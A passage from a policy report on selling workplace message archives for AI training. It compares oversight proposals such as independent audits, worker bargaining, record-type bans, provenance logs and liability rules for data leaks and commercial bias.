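Privacy exclusions might make an archive more one-sided. Spirit's November terms keep data on revenue and operations but remove grievance filings, safety records and disciplinary files, where staff object to what the company does and harm sometimes comes to light. The terms also remove performance reviews, which often contain targets, so the overall effect could go either way. The exclusions are still justified because the people in those files need the protection, but a buyer should test the model's objectives after scrubbing, using the records that remain.

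### Comparing the proposals

Proposals for better oversight address different parts of the problem.

| Proposal | Main risk it addresses | Main cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent assessors | Developers overlook or hide failures | Another firm sees sensitive records | A clean audit may only mean that the auditor missed something |
| Workers' consent or bargaining | Companies use messages against the writers' wishes | Slower sales and less complete archives | Few employees can refuse freely |
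| Bans on some record types | The most harmful records leak | Sellers lose revenue | People discuss the same subjects in email |
| Provenance logs | Nobody can trace a leak or bias to its source | Every intermediary must keep records | A log prevents nothing by itself |
| Liability | Developers ignore harm that falls on others | Insurance and lawsuits | Victims seldom learn what happened |

Independent assessment has the most political support. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation and dozens of other groups asked the Senate to make audits mandatory and independent (ARI, 2026). A White House group, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. An auditor that the developer hires and pays has a reason to be lenient, as does a contractor that scrubs an archive for its buyer. A regulator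 could instead choose the auditor and charge the developer. Whoever chooses, the assignment has to explicitly include data leaks and commercial bias, such as a preference for vouchers, because an auditor who tests only whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks won't find them.

Individual consent works badly for conversations. If 5% of employees refuse, and the seller removes every thread in which one of them took part, it loses about 40% of threads with ten participants ($1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40$), probably including many of the discussions that buyers value most. Collective bargaining avoids this, because a union can agree to one set of terms for everyone. According to experts quoted in Law360's *Union In Uncharted Territory With Spirit Data Deal Objection*, the Spirit dispute gave unions an early chance to influence privacy standards. Neither consent nor bargaining protects the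 suppliers and customers whose details appear in the same messages.

A ban on medical, disciplinary and safety files is easy to check, since an inspector can see whether a folder is in the delivery, but it misses sensitive remarks in ordinary email. Washington's bill would cover those remarks because it applies to workplace records generally. It would also stop sales that the staff would welcome, such as one that paid their last wages.

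Provenance logs deserve more attention in the debate. A useful log would record which archives a model trained on, who had permission to sell them, how a contractor processed them, and at which stage of training the developer used them. Without it, a developer can't comply with a deletion order, investigate a leak or run the three-way experiment. The information has to pass intact through two or three intermediaries. Developers will object that the log reveals their suppliers, but they could show it to a regulator in confidence. A seller could also plant its own markers in an archive before the sale. If the contractor left them in place, an auditor with access to the model's probabilities could check whether a log omitted that archive.

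Logs would also make liability more workable. A supplier whose discount leaks can rarely prove that the leak came from the model's weights, because proof requires the training data and a comparison model that only the developer can supply. A legislature could tell courts to presume that the model caused the leak if the developer kept no log or ran no release tests, and let the developer rebut this. Developers would then have a financial reason to keep logs and run tests, even where no supervisor examines them. The rule would be unfair to a small company that fine-tunes a model for a few staff, so the legislature should limit it to models that outsiders can use.
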